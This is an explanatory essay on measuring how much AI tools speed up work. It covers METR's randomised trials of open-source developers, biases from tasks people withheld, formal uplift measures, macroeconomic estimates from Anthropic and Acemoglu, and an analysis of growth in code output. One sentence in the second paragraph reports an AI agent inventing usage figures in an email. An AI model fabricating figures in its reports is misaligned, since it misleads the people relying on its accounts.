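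Informal trials also let people test a system on their own work. If a translator wants to know whether to use a system for her contracts, trying it on ten of them may be more useful to her than hundreds of GDPval results from other occupations. Those contracts involve the files, client habits and standard of quality that matter to her. Her findings may not apply to other translators, but that may not matter for her decision.

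Informal trials can also find problems that a benchmark designer is unlikely to think of, such as ones involving onion contracts. Andon Labs had built a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, before it worked on the real one, but Anthropic says that simulations have limits and that the real shop produced a wide variety of unexpected situations. Once someone has seen an agent invent usage figures in an email, researchers can design a test to measure how often that happens.

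METR argues that a single impressive demonstration is evidence of what a system can do, and that transcripts of everyday work can show failures that curated benchmarks miss. Such transcripts can't show how a system would do on tasks people never give it.

### A cheap way to get better evidence

A few precautions would make most informal trials much more informative. Suppose the translator wants to know whether a system can draft translations of her supply contracts. She should first practise on some old ones until she has instructions that work reasonably well, so that a failure in the real test is less likely to come from a bad prompt. Then she can take the 20 most recent contracts she didn't practise on and remove her finished translations from the folder the system will use. Before running the test, she should write down which model and tools she will use, how many attempts each contract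 gets, and which errors make a draft unusable.

She should run each contract about three times, to see whether the system always fails on the same ones. The 60 runs would still cover only 20 contracts. If 16 of the 20 first drafts are usable, the 95% confidence interval for the share of usable drafts is about 56% to 94%.

A colleague can do the grading. The translator gives all the files the same layout and neutral names, mixes the AI's drafts with her own old translations, and doesn't reveal which are which. The grades for her own work provide a human baseline. If the colleague also rejects three of her translations, the system's four failures are weaker evidence that it translates worse than she does.

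Finally, she should time everything, including the failures. Suppose she needs six hours to translate a contract herself. With the system, she spends 15 minutes setting up each contract, then two hours checking and correcting each of the 16 usable drafts. For the other four, she spends an hour discovering that the draft is unusable and six hours translating from scratch. The 20 contracts take 65 hours instead of 120, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. If she had counted only the setup time, she would have reported working 24 times as fast.

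## What do randomised trials of people working with AI measure?

The translator who spent 65 hours on 20 contracts with AI never translated them without it. She assumed that each would have taken her six hours, or 120 in total. In a randomised trial, she would toss a coin for each contract to decide whether to use AI, then compare the average times of the two groups. One group might still be harder than the other, but only by chance, and she could calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

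Statisticians call the difference AI makes in such a trial its treatment effect. AI researchers often call it "uplift", meaning the factor or percentage by which access to AI changes a person's speed, output or success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that "uplift" implies an improvement, although a treatment effect can be negative.

### Randomising tasks, people or teams

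If researchers randomise tasks, each person works both with and without AI, so differences between fast and slow workers largely cancel out. This helps a lot when few people take part. But it requires that whether someone uses AI on one task doesn't change how long their other tasks take. The translator might learn a client's terminology while translating one contract by hand, which would help her finish the next one faster with AI.

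Randomising people avoids this problem but takes many more participants, because one group may by chance contain faster workers. Randomising whole teams makes sense when colleagues affect one another. Suppose half the translators in an agency get AI and send twice as many drafts to the same three revisers. The other translators wait longer for revisions, which makes AI look more helpful than it is. Some questions also arise only when people work together. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a field experiment on how AI affects performance, social engagement and the way people combine their expertise when they collaborate.

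### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR randomised tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

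Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own times, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

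The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The estimate comes from a regression of roughly this form:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast) + error

In this regression, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is how long the developer expected the task to take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, so b = 0.174 means a 19% increase. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the regression corrects for the AI-allowed tasks, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts.

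Recht (2025), in *are developers finally out of a job*, objects that the trial violates a standard assumption and so has to rely on a statistical model. Part of that assumption is that using AI on one task doesn't affect the others. The developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin tosses and sometimes worked on several at once, so some interference between tasks is likely. The model did not create the slowdown, since the raw averages showed a larger one. But neither the model nor the raw averages remove the interference, and nobody knows which way it shifted the result.

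The 19% slowdown is also the effect of being allowed to use AI, rather than of using it. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. If being allowed to use AI had no effect on those tasks, using it slowed the others by about 23%.

### Why did the developers think they were faster?

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the cut had been 20%. For work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, later believed they had needed about 80, and actually needed about 119. Experts whom METR asked to predict the result were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% cut and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

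The developers misjudged how AI would affect the time their tasks took, but they were reasonably good at judging how long one task would take compared with another. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

One participant, who maintains software that imitates much of a web browser, did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends. One task that the developer expected to take 30 minutes took over four hours with AI. The AI agents didn't follow the style of neighbouring files and got stuck on trivial errors, and one model kept adding a constant that the web standard doesn't contain. The developer found it more fun to have an agent write dozens of similar tests than to write them by hand, but doubted that it was any faster. People could easily mistake less tedious work like this for faster work. Another participant used to look at social media while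 the AI was working and carry on long after it had finished. Both wrote these accounts after they knew the result, which may have affected what they remembered.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The trial was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

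### What the slowdown doesn't show

METR expected people to overgeneralise the finding, because many readers had wrongly taken its earlier work on time horizons to apply to all tasks. In an article about how it communicates surprising results, METR explains that it considered emphasising the gap between what developers believed and what happened, which had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. It decided that this would understate the slowdown it had measured, so it put the slowdown in the title of its main graph and added details about the developers and projects.

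The trial gives little support for one online commenter's generalisation that AI was more likely to slow programmers down than speed them up, except for the most incompetent ones doing the most standard tasks. Its developers were unusually familiar with their code, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI could speed up even these developers.

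The confidence interval of 2% to 39% doesn't account for how much the result would change with other developers, projects or tools. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that the effect of AI varies between populations as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. If so, repeated trials could plausibly find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, even with no further progress in AI. The range depends on how good a guide those trials are to coding tools, but some allowance for variation between populations is necessary when generalising from one trial to a whole profession.

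### The follow-up trial

In August 2025, METR started a second trial. By then, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first one, and over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

For the ten returning developers, AI changed the time per task by an estimated −18% (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was −4% (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. The −18% is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate of +19%, which covers all 16 original developers rather than only the ten who came back.

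METR thinks AI tools were probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. Recruiting had become harder because more developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI, though METR thinks the main cause was their high expectations of AI.

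The developers who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks held back is unknown. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. At least one participant in the first trial also held back important or daunting tasks, but the problem gets worse as people expect more from AI.

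Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take two hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 1.9 hours each and the other three to half an hour each. The whole list takes 20 hours without AI and 14.8 with it, a saving of 26%. If she correctly guesses which three tasks AI would help with most and keeps them out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13.3 with it. The trial then finds a saving of only 5%, even though it assigns tasks fairly at random.

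Some developers also submitted tasks but didn't complete them if they had to work without AI. One developer completed none of their no-AI tasks. These missing tasks can make a speedup look like a slowdown. Suppose half the tasks take two hours by hand and half take eight, and AI halves the time for all of them. The true averages are five hours without AI and 2.5 with it. If developers abandon every eight-hour task they would have to do by hand, the average without AI falls to two hours, and AI seems to make work 25% slower. METR's regression would correct for this if developers had forecast the lengths accurately, but it can't correct for tasks that people abandon because they turn out harder than expected.

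Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might spend 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the 40 minutes it runs. If the task would take 50 minutes by hand, AI has cut the time by 60% if she leaves out the wait, or increased it by 20% if she counts it. METR's developers often worked on unrelated tasks while they waited, and some found it difficult to report their time.

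METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That seems likely, since expectations of AI were highest among the missing people and for the missing tasks. But expectations were badly wrong in the first trial, so we can't use them to estimate how much AI would have sped up the missing tasks. Some developers also said that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. METR's estimates don't account for this, and it could bias them in either direction.

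*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to roughly estimate the bias. Across the whole sample, AI sped up tasks by 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the top of the observed range. This raised the overall estimate to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, including the one-hour cut-off. But the true figure could be higher, because the missing tasks could include some far outside the observed range, such as one that takes two hours with AI and 20 by hand.

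### Trials in other kinds of work

Most trials from before 2025 found that AI helped. Researchers had found gains in programming, professional writing and customer support, and less experienced workers tended to gain the most. Some of the programming results are hard to apply to ordinary work. In a well-known trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, programmers built a very basic web server in JavaScript. Becker and colleagues consider this task unrepresentative and probably similar to much of what the AI had seen in training.

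Field experiments at companies are more realistic. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three, which together covered 4,867 developers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The paper also reports that Copilot raised the number of code changes developers submitted each week by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at the consulting firm Accenture. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers made most of the gains in the three experiments, while senior developers who knew their code sped up little or not at all. METR's participants were all senior developers who knew their code, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

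More recent trials often test whether AI lets people do work they couldn't do before. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their skills (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools, partly on tasks beyond their curriculum (*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, 2026). Klier had staff of a multinational industrial company gather knowledge, package it and create something new (*Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, 2026).

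| Participants | What they did | AI | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, published 2023 | One fixed task | GitHub Copilot | Speed | 56% speedup |
| 4,867 company developers | Their normal work | Coding assistant | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| 573 consultants | Fixed data science tasks | ChatGPT | Scores | Higher on three tasks, but below experts |
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Their own tasks | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% more |
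| 57 open-source developers, from August 2025 | Their own tasks | Tools of their choice, including agents | Time per task | 18% less (returning) and 4% less (new), both uncertain |
| 128 industrial company staff, published 2026 | Three fixed tasks | Generative AI | Speed and quality | Faster on all three; quality rose on two and fell on one |
| 673 IT apprentices, published 2026 | Fixed tasks | Generative AI | Productivity | 26–31 percentage points higher on tasks beyond their training |

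These percentages are not directly comparable. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79). Counts of tasks or code changes can also rise without anyone getting more done, because a developer can split one job into three. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

The choice of outcome can determine whether AI seems to help. In Klier's trial, AI sped up all three tasks but lowered the quality of the knowledge people gathered. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher on data science tasks, but when Wiles and colleagues later had them answer technical questions without it, they found no evidence that these consultants did better than the control group. Brosch and colleagues found that AI did not reduce the apprentices' immediate understanding of the tasks, but this does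 not show what they would remember a month later.

### Why trials go out of date, and what the guidelines ask for

METR published its first trial in July 2025, only a month after it finished collecting data. Even so, Claude Code became generally available in late May, when the trial was nearly over. Trials that go through journal review usually take much longer to publish.

Trial results may go out of date quickly as AI models improve. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model). METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, but it suggests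 that a trial of the best tools in February 2026 could have been well out of date by the summer. Results can also age as people learn what to delegate to an agent and what to check.

*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines for such trials. One principle behind them is that others should be able to see and repeat what the researchers did. Researchers should choose a unit of randomisation that fits how participants affect one another, check that the control group isn't secretly using AI, and keep the same model version throughout the trial. They should also state which people, tasks, workplaces and AI systems their conclusions cover.

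Keeping everyone on one version of the AI makes it clear what the researchers tested, but a developer who would normally switch to a better model in the third month has to stay with the old one. METR let the developers in its trial use whatever tools they liked, which is closer to real work, so its result applies to a mixture of tools that no one can recreate exactly.

The guidelines also require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims. METR's slowdown would not meet this standard, because an interval of 2% to 39% implies a p-value of about 0.03. The corresponding 99.5% interval runs from roughly −5% to +49%. The perception gap easily meets the standard, because the 20% saving developers perceived is about five standard errors from the measured effect. METR was therefore right to regard the gap as its more robust finding.

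### Can better designs solve the problem?

METR lists giving everyone the same task as a possible remedy. Participants then can't hold back the tasks they most want AI for, and researchers can check all the results the same way. But a task that a stranger can start immediately doesn't depend on years of experience with a particular project, and that experience was one of the likely reasons for the slowdown in 2025. Fixed-task trials therefore tend to miss the conditions in which AI helps least.

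Fixed tasks are also easier to repeat. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes paying engineers to do the same 50 tasks, of about an hour each, with every major new model. At around $10,000 a round, this is cheap enough to keep up with new releases. Each round would need different engineers, because someone who has seen a task before will be much faster. However, engineers in a later round may be better at using AI than those in an earlier one, and their improvement would be mistaken for the model's. Randomly assigning old and new models within the same round, as METR did in its pilot, avoids this.

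More people might agree to work without AI if trials were shorter and more intensive, especially if the pay were higher. At $150 an hour, the work in METR's first trial would have cost about $74,000 (246 tasks × 2 hours × $150), which is small compared with what companies spend on AI tools. But a two-day trial can't show whether people get better at using AI over several months. People who have relied on agents for a year may also be out of practice at coding by hand, which would make the benefit of AI look larger than it would for someone who had kept in practice.

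METR could also randomise people, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to submit some tasks and hold back others because of the randomisation. But those assigned to work without AI for the whole trial would be more likely to refuse or drop out, and the estimate would be much less precise. If developers' typical times had a standard deviation of about 40%, a trial with 57 developers in two groups would give a 95% interval extending roughly 20% either side of the estimate, however many tasks each person completed. Narrowing it to 10% either side would take about 250 developers. Measuring everyone's speed before the trial would reduce that number, if researchers could find enough developers willing to work without AI for the measurement.

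METR also plans to use questionnaires, including its survey of technical workers, and records of everyday work. These cover people who would never join a trial, but the perception gap is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

Comparing two AI models avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. An employer can use the comparison to judge how much a better model is worth, but it doesn't show how much AI helps overall. In principle, researchers could estimate that by multiplying the results of several comparisons. If one model makes people 1.2 times as fast as working by hand, and the next makes them 1.8 times as fast as the first, the total is about 2.2 times. This works only if the tasks and people are similar at each step, but people with better tools take on different work. METR now distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now,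 and uplift in the value of their work. For example, a developer might use an agent to finish in one hour a task that would have taken her ten by hand. The agent made her ten times as fast at that task, but it didn't save her nine hours if she would never have spent ten hours on it.

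## How does time saved on tasks become extra output?

The translator who finished 20 contracts in 65 hours instead of 120 saved 55 hours. If similar contracts are waiting, she can translate about 17 more. If she has no more work, she can go home early, which benefits her but doesn't add to her output. Or she might write a style guide for her biggest client, a job that never seemed worth a week of her time. She translates contracts 1.8 times as fast in all three cases, so to estimate her extra output we also need to know how she uses the saved hours.

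### Three measures of uplift

METR uses "old tasks" for the work people would do on a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" for the work they do once AI is available, including anything they still do by hand. Uplift on old tasks is how many times as fast someone could do the old tasks with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times as long the new tasks would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times as valuable the day's work becomes when people are free to change what they do.

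Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give a formula for each. Let t₀ and t₁ be the time a task takes without and with AI, x₀ and x₁ the amount of it in the old and new mix of work, and u the value of a mix. The sums run over all tasks:

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

uplift in value = u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀)

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

Under certain assumptions, the first is never larger than the second, and the second is never larger than the third. Suppose a translator's uplift on old tasks is 1.5. With AI, she could do 1.5 times as much of everything she used to do in the same hours, and so produce 1.5 times the value. She would pick a different mix of tasks only if it were worth at least that much to her, so her uplift in value is at least 1.5.

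Now suppose her uplift on new tasks is 3. Without AI, she could have done a third as much of each new task in a day. She did her old tasks instead, so they must have been worth at least a third of what she produces now, and her uplift in value is at most 3. Economists have used the same reasoning since the 1920s, with money in place of hours, to work out how much better off shoppers are when prices fall.

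The argument assumes that she works the same total hours and that AI makes no task slower. It also assumes that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much. If it isn't, her uplift in value depends on how much she was producing to begin with.

The most doubtful assumption is that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI speeds up each one. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR adds that people may also use AI on a task to learn how to use it, and that there is no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks. Any of these problems could change the order of the three measures.

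METR's main example is a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which takes an hour. The value of the day's work is the square root of documents × pull requests, so the engineer does best by splitting the time equally and producing four of each. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests.

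- The old tasks took 8 hours and would now take 6, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%.
- Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or +41%.
- The new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%.

The three figures differ more when AI speeds up a task more. Suppose a pull request took five hours by hand and takes one with AI. The engineer used to produce four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day, and now produces four of each. With AI, the old day's tasks would take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 67%. The new day's tasks would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 200%. Value rises from √3.2 to √16, an increase of 124%. Someone who had timed every task perfectly, but didn't know how the engineer valued documents against pull requests, could say only that the gain was between 67% and 200%.

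Much of the evidence in earlier sections measures uplift on new tasks. METR's estimate from Claude Code transcripts, for example, covers only work that people chose to do with AI. As habits change, trials can shift from measuring uplift on old tasks to measuring it on new ones. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, points out that most developers in METR's first trial did not yet use AI in their work, so the tasks they listed were close to old tasks. By the follow-up, many developers had changed what they worked on. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value, as the theory predicts.

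### Work that people do only because it is cheap

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading when AI makes a very long task take almost no time. Cunningham describes spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would have taken eight hours by hand. Counting those eight hours as output gives 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, even though nobody would have spent every working day reviewing literature. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task". If a Cadillac cost as much as a Toyota, many Toyota drivers would buy one, but they would not be better off by the Cadillac's old price.

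Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app at the first attempt. Each app would have taken months to build by hand. But he had not built any with the weaker tools he already had, so each app was worth less to him than the effort of building it with those tools, and therefore much less than months of work.

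The extra gain can still be large. A researcher may have wanted to run an analysis for years but never quite had the time. The analysis would then be worth nearly as much as the time it would have taken by hand. Asking what people would have done without AI, or what they did when AI was slightly worse, can help distinguish such cases from those where the gain is small. Cunningham suggests an experiment that adds an artificial delay to AI tools. If people drop a task when it takes five minutes longer, it can't have been worth much more than the time they were spending on it.

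Some people report that AI makes them two to ten times as productive, yet productivity in their economies is growing only modestly. Cadillac tasks may explain part of this gap. They can't explain all of it, because many workers use AI little or not at all, and some of the reports are probably wrong.

### From chatbot conversations to the whole economy

*Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, Anthropic, 2025) uses records of chatbot use to estimate AI's effect on the US economy. METR summarises the calculation in three steps. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of O\*NET tasks, weighted by wages. Claude cuts the time these tasks take by 80%, according to a language model's estimate, so people do them five times as fast. The productivity gain is then about 0.11 × ln 5, where ln is the natural logarithm.

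The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the size of that improvement multiplied by the part's share of costs. If tasks with an 11% share become 1% more productive, output rises by 0.11%. Making a task five times as fast is like making about 160 improvements of 1% in a row. If the share stays at 11% throughout, the gains add up to about 0.177, which METR reports as roughly 17%.

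The theorem covers only small changes. To apply it to a fivefold speedup, Tamkin and McCrory had to assume that people keep spending the same share of their time on the faster tasks, and so do five times as many of them. If people instead did more of everything in the old proportions, the gain would be about 10%, since 1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.11 ÷ 5) is 1.096.

METR thinks the 17% is probably too high, because each O\*NET "task" is a group of tasks. For example, one entry for translators is to read written materials, such as legal documents or news reports, and rewrite them in another language. A request to translate one paragraph into French falls under that entry, but Claude may well make translating the paragraph five times as fast without doing the same for a legal document. On the other hand, the 11% is a share of the work people did before AI, so the 17% could be too low if people have since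 moved towards the tasks AI speeds up most.

Suppose a translator works 40 hours a week and spends 30 of them on that entry: 29 on contracts and one on short, informal texts. AI makes the short texts five times as fast but doesn't help with contracts, so she takes on more short texts and now spends two hours on them and 28 on contracts. Someone looking at her Claude conversations would see a fivefold speedup on an entry that still takes up 75% of her week. The formula then gives 0.75 × ln 5, or about 1.2, which would mean her output has more than tripled.

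Her old week's work would now take 39.2 hours, an uplift of 2%. Her new week's work would have taken 48 hours by hand, an uplift of 20%. Her gain in value is somewhere between the two.

Real translators probably use AI for far more than short texts, so the error in Anthropic's estimate is likely to be much smaller than in this example. But a larger sample of conversations would not reduce it. Researchers would need to know what share of the work within each O\*NET entry people did with Claude, and how much of that work they would have done anyway. People are also more likely to bring Claude the tasks it speeds up most, a selection effect that Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge.

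### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much smaller

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same kind of formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and estimated a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. Based on the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, he took about 20% of the economy's work to be within reach of AI. He then used a study of computer vision to assume that automating 23% of this work would be profitable within a decade, which left 4.6% of all work. Two early experiments with language models gave an average saving in labour costs of 27%. Since labour makes up a little over half of all costs, this was a saving of about 14.4% of the total cost of the work. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

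| | Anthropic | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 11% | 4.6% |
| Saving on that work | 80% of the time | 27% of the labour cost |
| Adjustment for costs other than labour | None | Multiplied by a little over one half |
| Gain in productivity | About 17% | At most 0.66% over ten years |

Most of the difference comes from the saving on each task. It enters Anthropic's formula as ln 5, or 1.61, and Acemoglu's as 0.27, which makes Anthropic's result six times as large. The share of work affected adds a factor of 2.4, and the adjustment for other costs adds a factor of 1.9. Multiplied together, the three factors give about 27, the ratio between the two estimates.

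Acemoglu's estimate that AI would profitably affect 4.6% of tasks by 2034 now looks too low. Claude alone was in regular use for a larger share of tasks by 2025, though regular use for part of a task is a weaker standard than profitable automation. His 27% saving came from experiments that compared people with and without AI, which is a better method than asking a language model how much time a chosen conversation saved. But the AI in those experiments is years out of date. Combining Anthropic's share of tasks with Acemoglu's saving gives a labour productivity gain of about 3%. That is probably a better guide to the AI of 2025 than either original figure, and too low for the AI of late 2026.

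Neither calculation includes products that don't exist yet or the possibility that AI speeds up research. A lasting increase in the pace of invention would eventually be worth much more than a one-off gain of 3%.

### Bottlenecks

Saving time on one part of a process may add little to total output. Suppose a translation takes three hours of drafting and three of revising, and AI makes drafting eight times as fast. The total falls from six hours to 3 hours 23 minutes, so an agency whose staff can do both jobs produces about 1.8 times as many translations. Even instant drafting would only double its output. If the drafters can't revise, output won't rise until the agency finds more revisers.

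Economists describe such cases with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because an extra left shoe is useless on its own. Butter and margarine have a high one. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, and people divide their time in the best way, Cunningham gives the change in output as:

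new output ÷ old output = ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

When σ is zero, this becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k), the formula for the agency whose staff can both draft and revise. When σ is one, it becomes k^s, the Cobb–Douglas case. People then spend the same share of their time on each kind of work no matter how fast it gets, as Tamkin and McCrory assumed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10% of work becomes twice as fast | 10% of work becomes five times as fast |
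|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% more output | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 40.0% |

The elasticity changes the gain by less than five percentage points for a twofold speedup, but for a fivefold speedup it determines whether the gain is modest or very large. So as AI gets faster at the tasks it can do, we need to know more about how those tasks fit with the rest of the work.

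The 10% in the table is the share of time people spent on the work before AI. Researchers who have only recent records will measure the share after AI instead. With an elasticity of two and a fivefold speedup, work that takes up 10% of people's time today took up only about 2% before, so the gain is 8.7% instead of 40%. Cunningham suspects that AI mostly speeds up work that can substitute for other work. If so, treating today's share as the share before AI makes the gain look larger than it is.

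### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what this implies about research. He defined "researcher uplift" as how many times faster researchers would have to do everything to get the same benefit without AI. An uplift of two is like giving every researcher a 48-hour day.

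Kwa assumed that coding took up half of researchers' time before AI and that AI has not sped up anything else they do. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83. He got similar answers for a wide range of elasticities.

| Elasticity between code and other work | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
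| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The answers are close because Kwa started from how much code people produced, not how fast they wrote it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. To have produced eight times as much code, they would have needed an extremely large coding speedup from AI, which would also have freed many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they would have moved most of their time into coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the output. The near-perfect agreement is partly luck, since the first-order effect of the elasticity happens to vanish when output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

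The calculation also rules out a strict bottleneck, where every extra line of code needs a matching amount of other work. With such a bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double researchers' output of code, but they produced eight times as much.

Faster researchers don't speed up research by the same factor, because they also need computing power to run experiments. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is roughly researcher uplift to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall rate of progress while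 its staff reported much larger personal gains.

### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

Kwa's conclusion assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2023, and he lists several reasons to doubt that assumption. The first is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote code that was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when they used AI (95% interval). If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as long, the increase in code after adjusting for length is about 4.4 times. Kwa combined this with a model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, and estimated a researcher uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

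Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier than the ones they replaced.

Much of the extra code may also be barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog predicted that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it so easy to produce low-value code. One reader replied that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge, but well-written code can still matter little. The production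 function accounts for some of this by making extra code less valuable as people write more of it, but it may not account for enough.

The last objection is that researchers may divide their time badly. Someone who enjoys directing agents, or whose manager counts lines of code, may write more code than is useful. This objection is the most serious because Kwa infers the code's value from people's choice to write it. A sceptic can accept every number in the table and still conclude that code is a poor substitute for thinking and that researchers are wasting time on it.

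The objections also compound. If the new code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains is worthless, then eight times as much code amounts to only 2.7 times as much useful code. That implies a researcher uplift of 1.6 and research that is 1.3 times as fast. Some of the code is also for Anthropic's products, and may attract customers without speeding up research.

Kwa, however, assumed that AI helps only with coding. If it also makes researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. His best guess is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic could narrow the range without a trial by measuring how much of their time researchers now spend coding. If it is 20%, for example, the elasticity is probably near 0.5. A reviewer could also sample merged changes and judge which ones anyone would have written by hand.

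### Measuring the pace of progress directly

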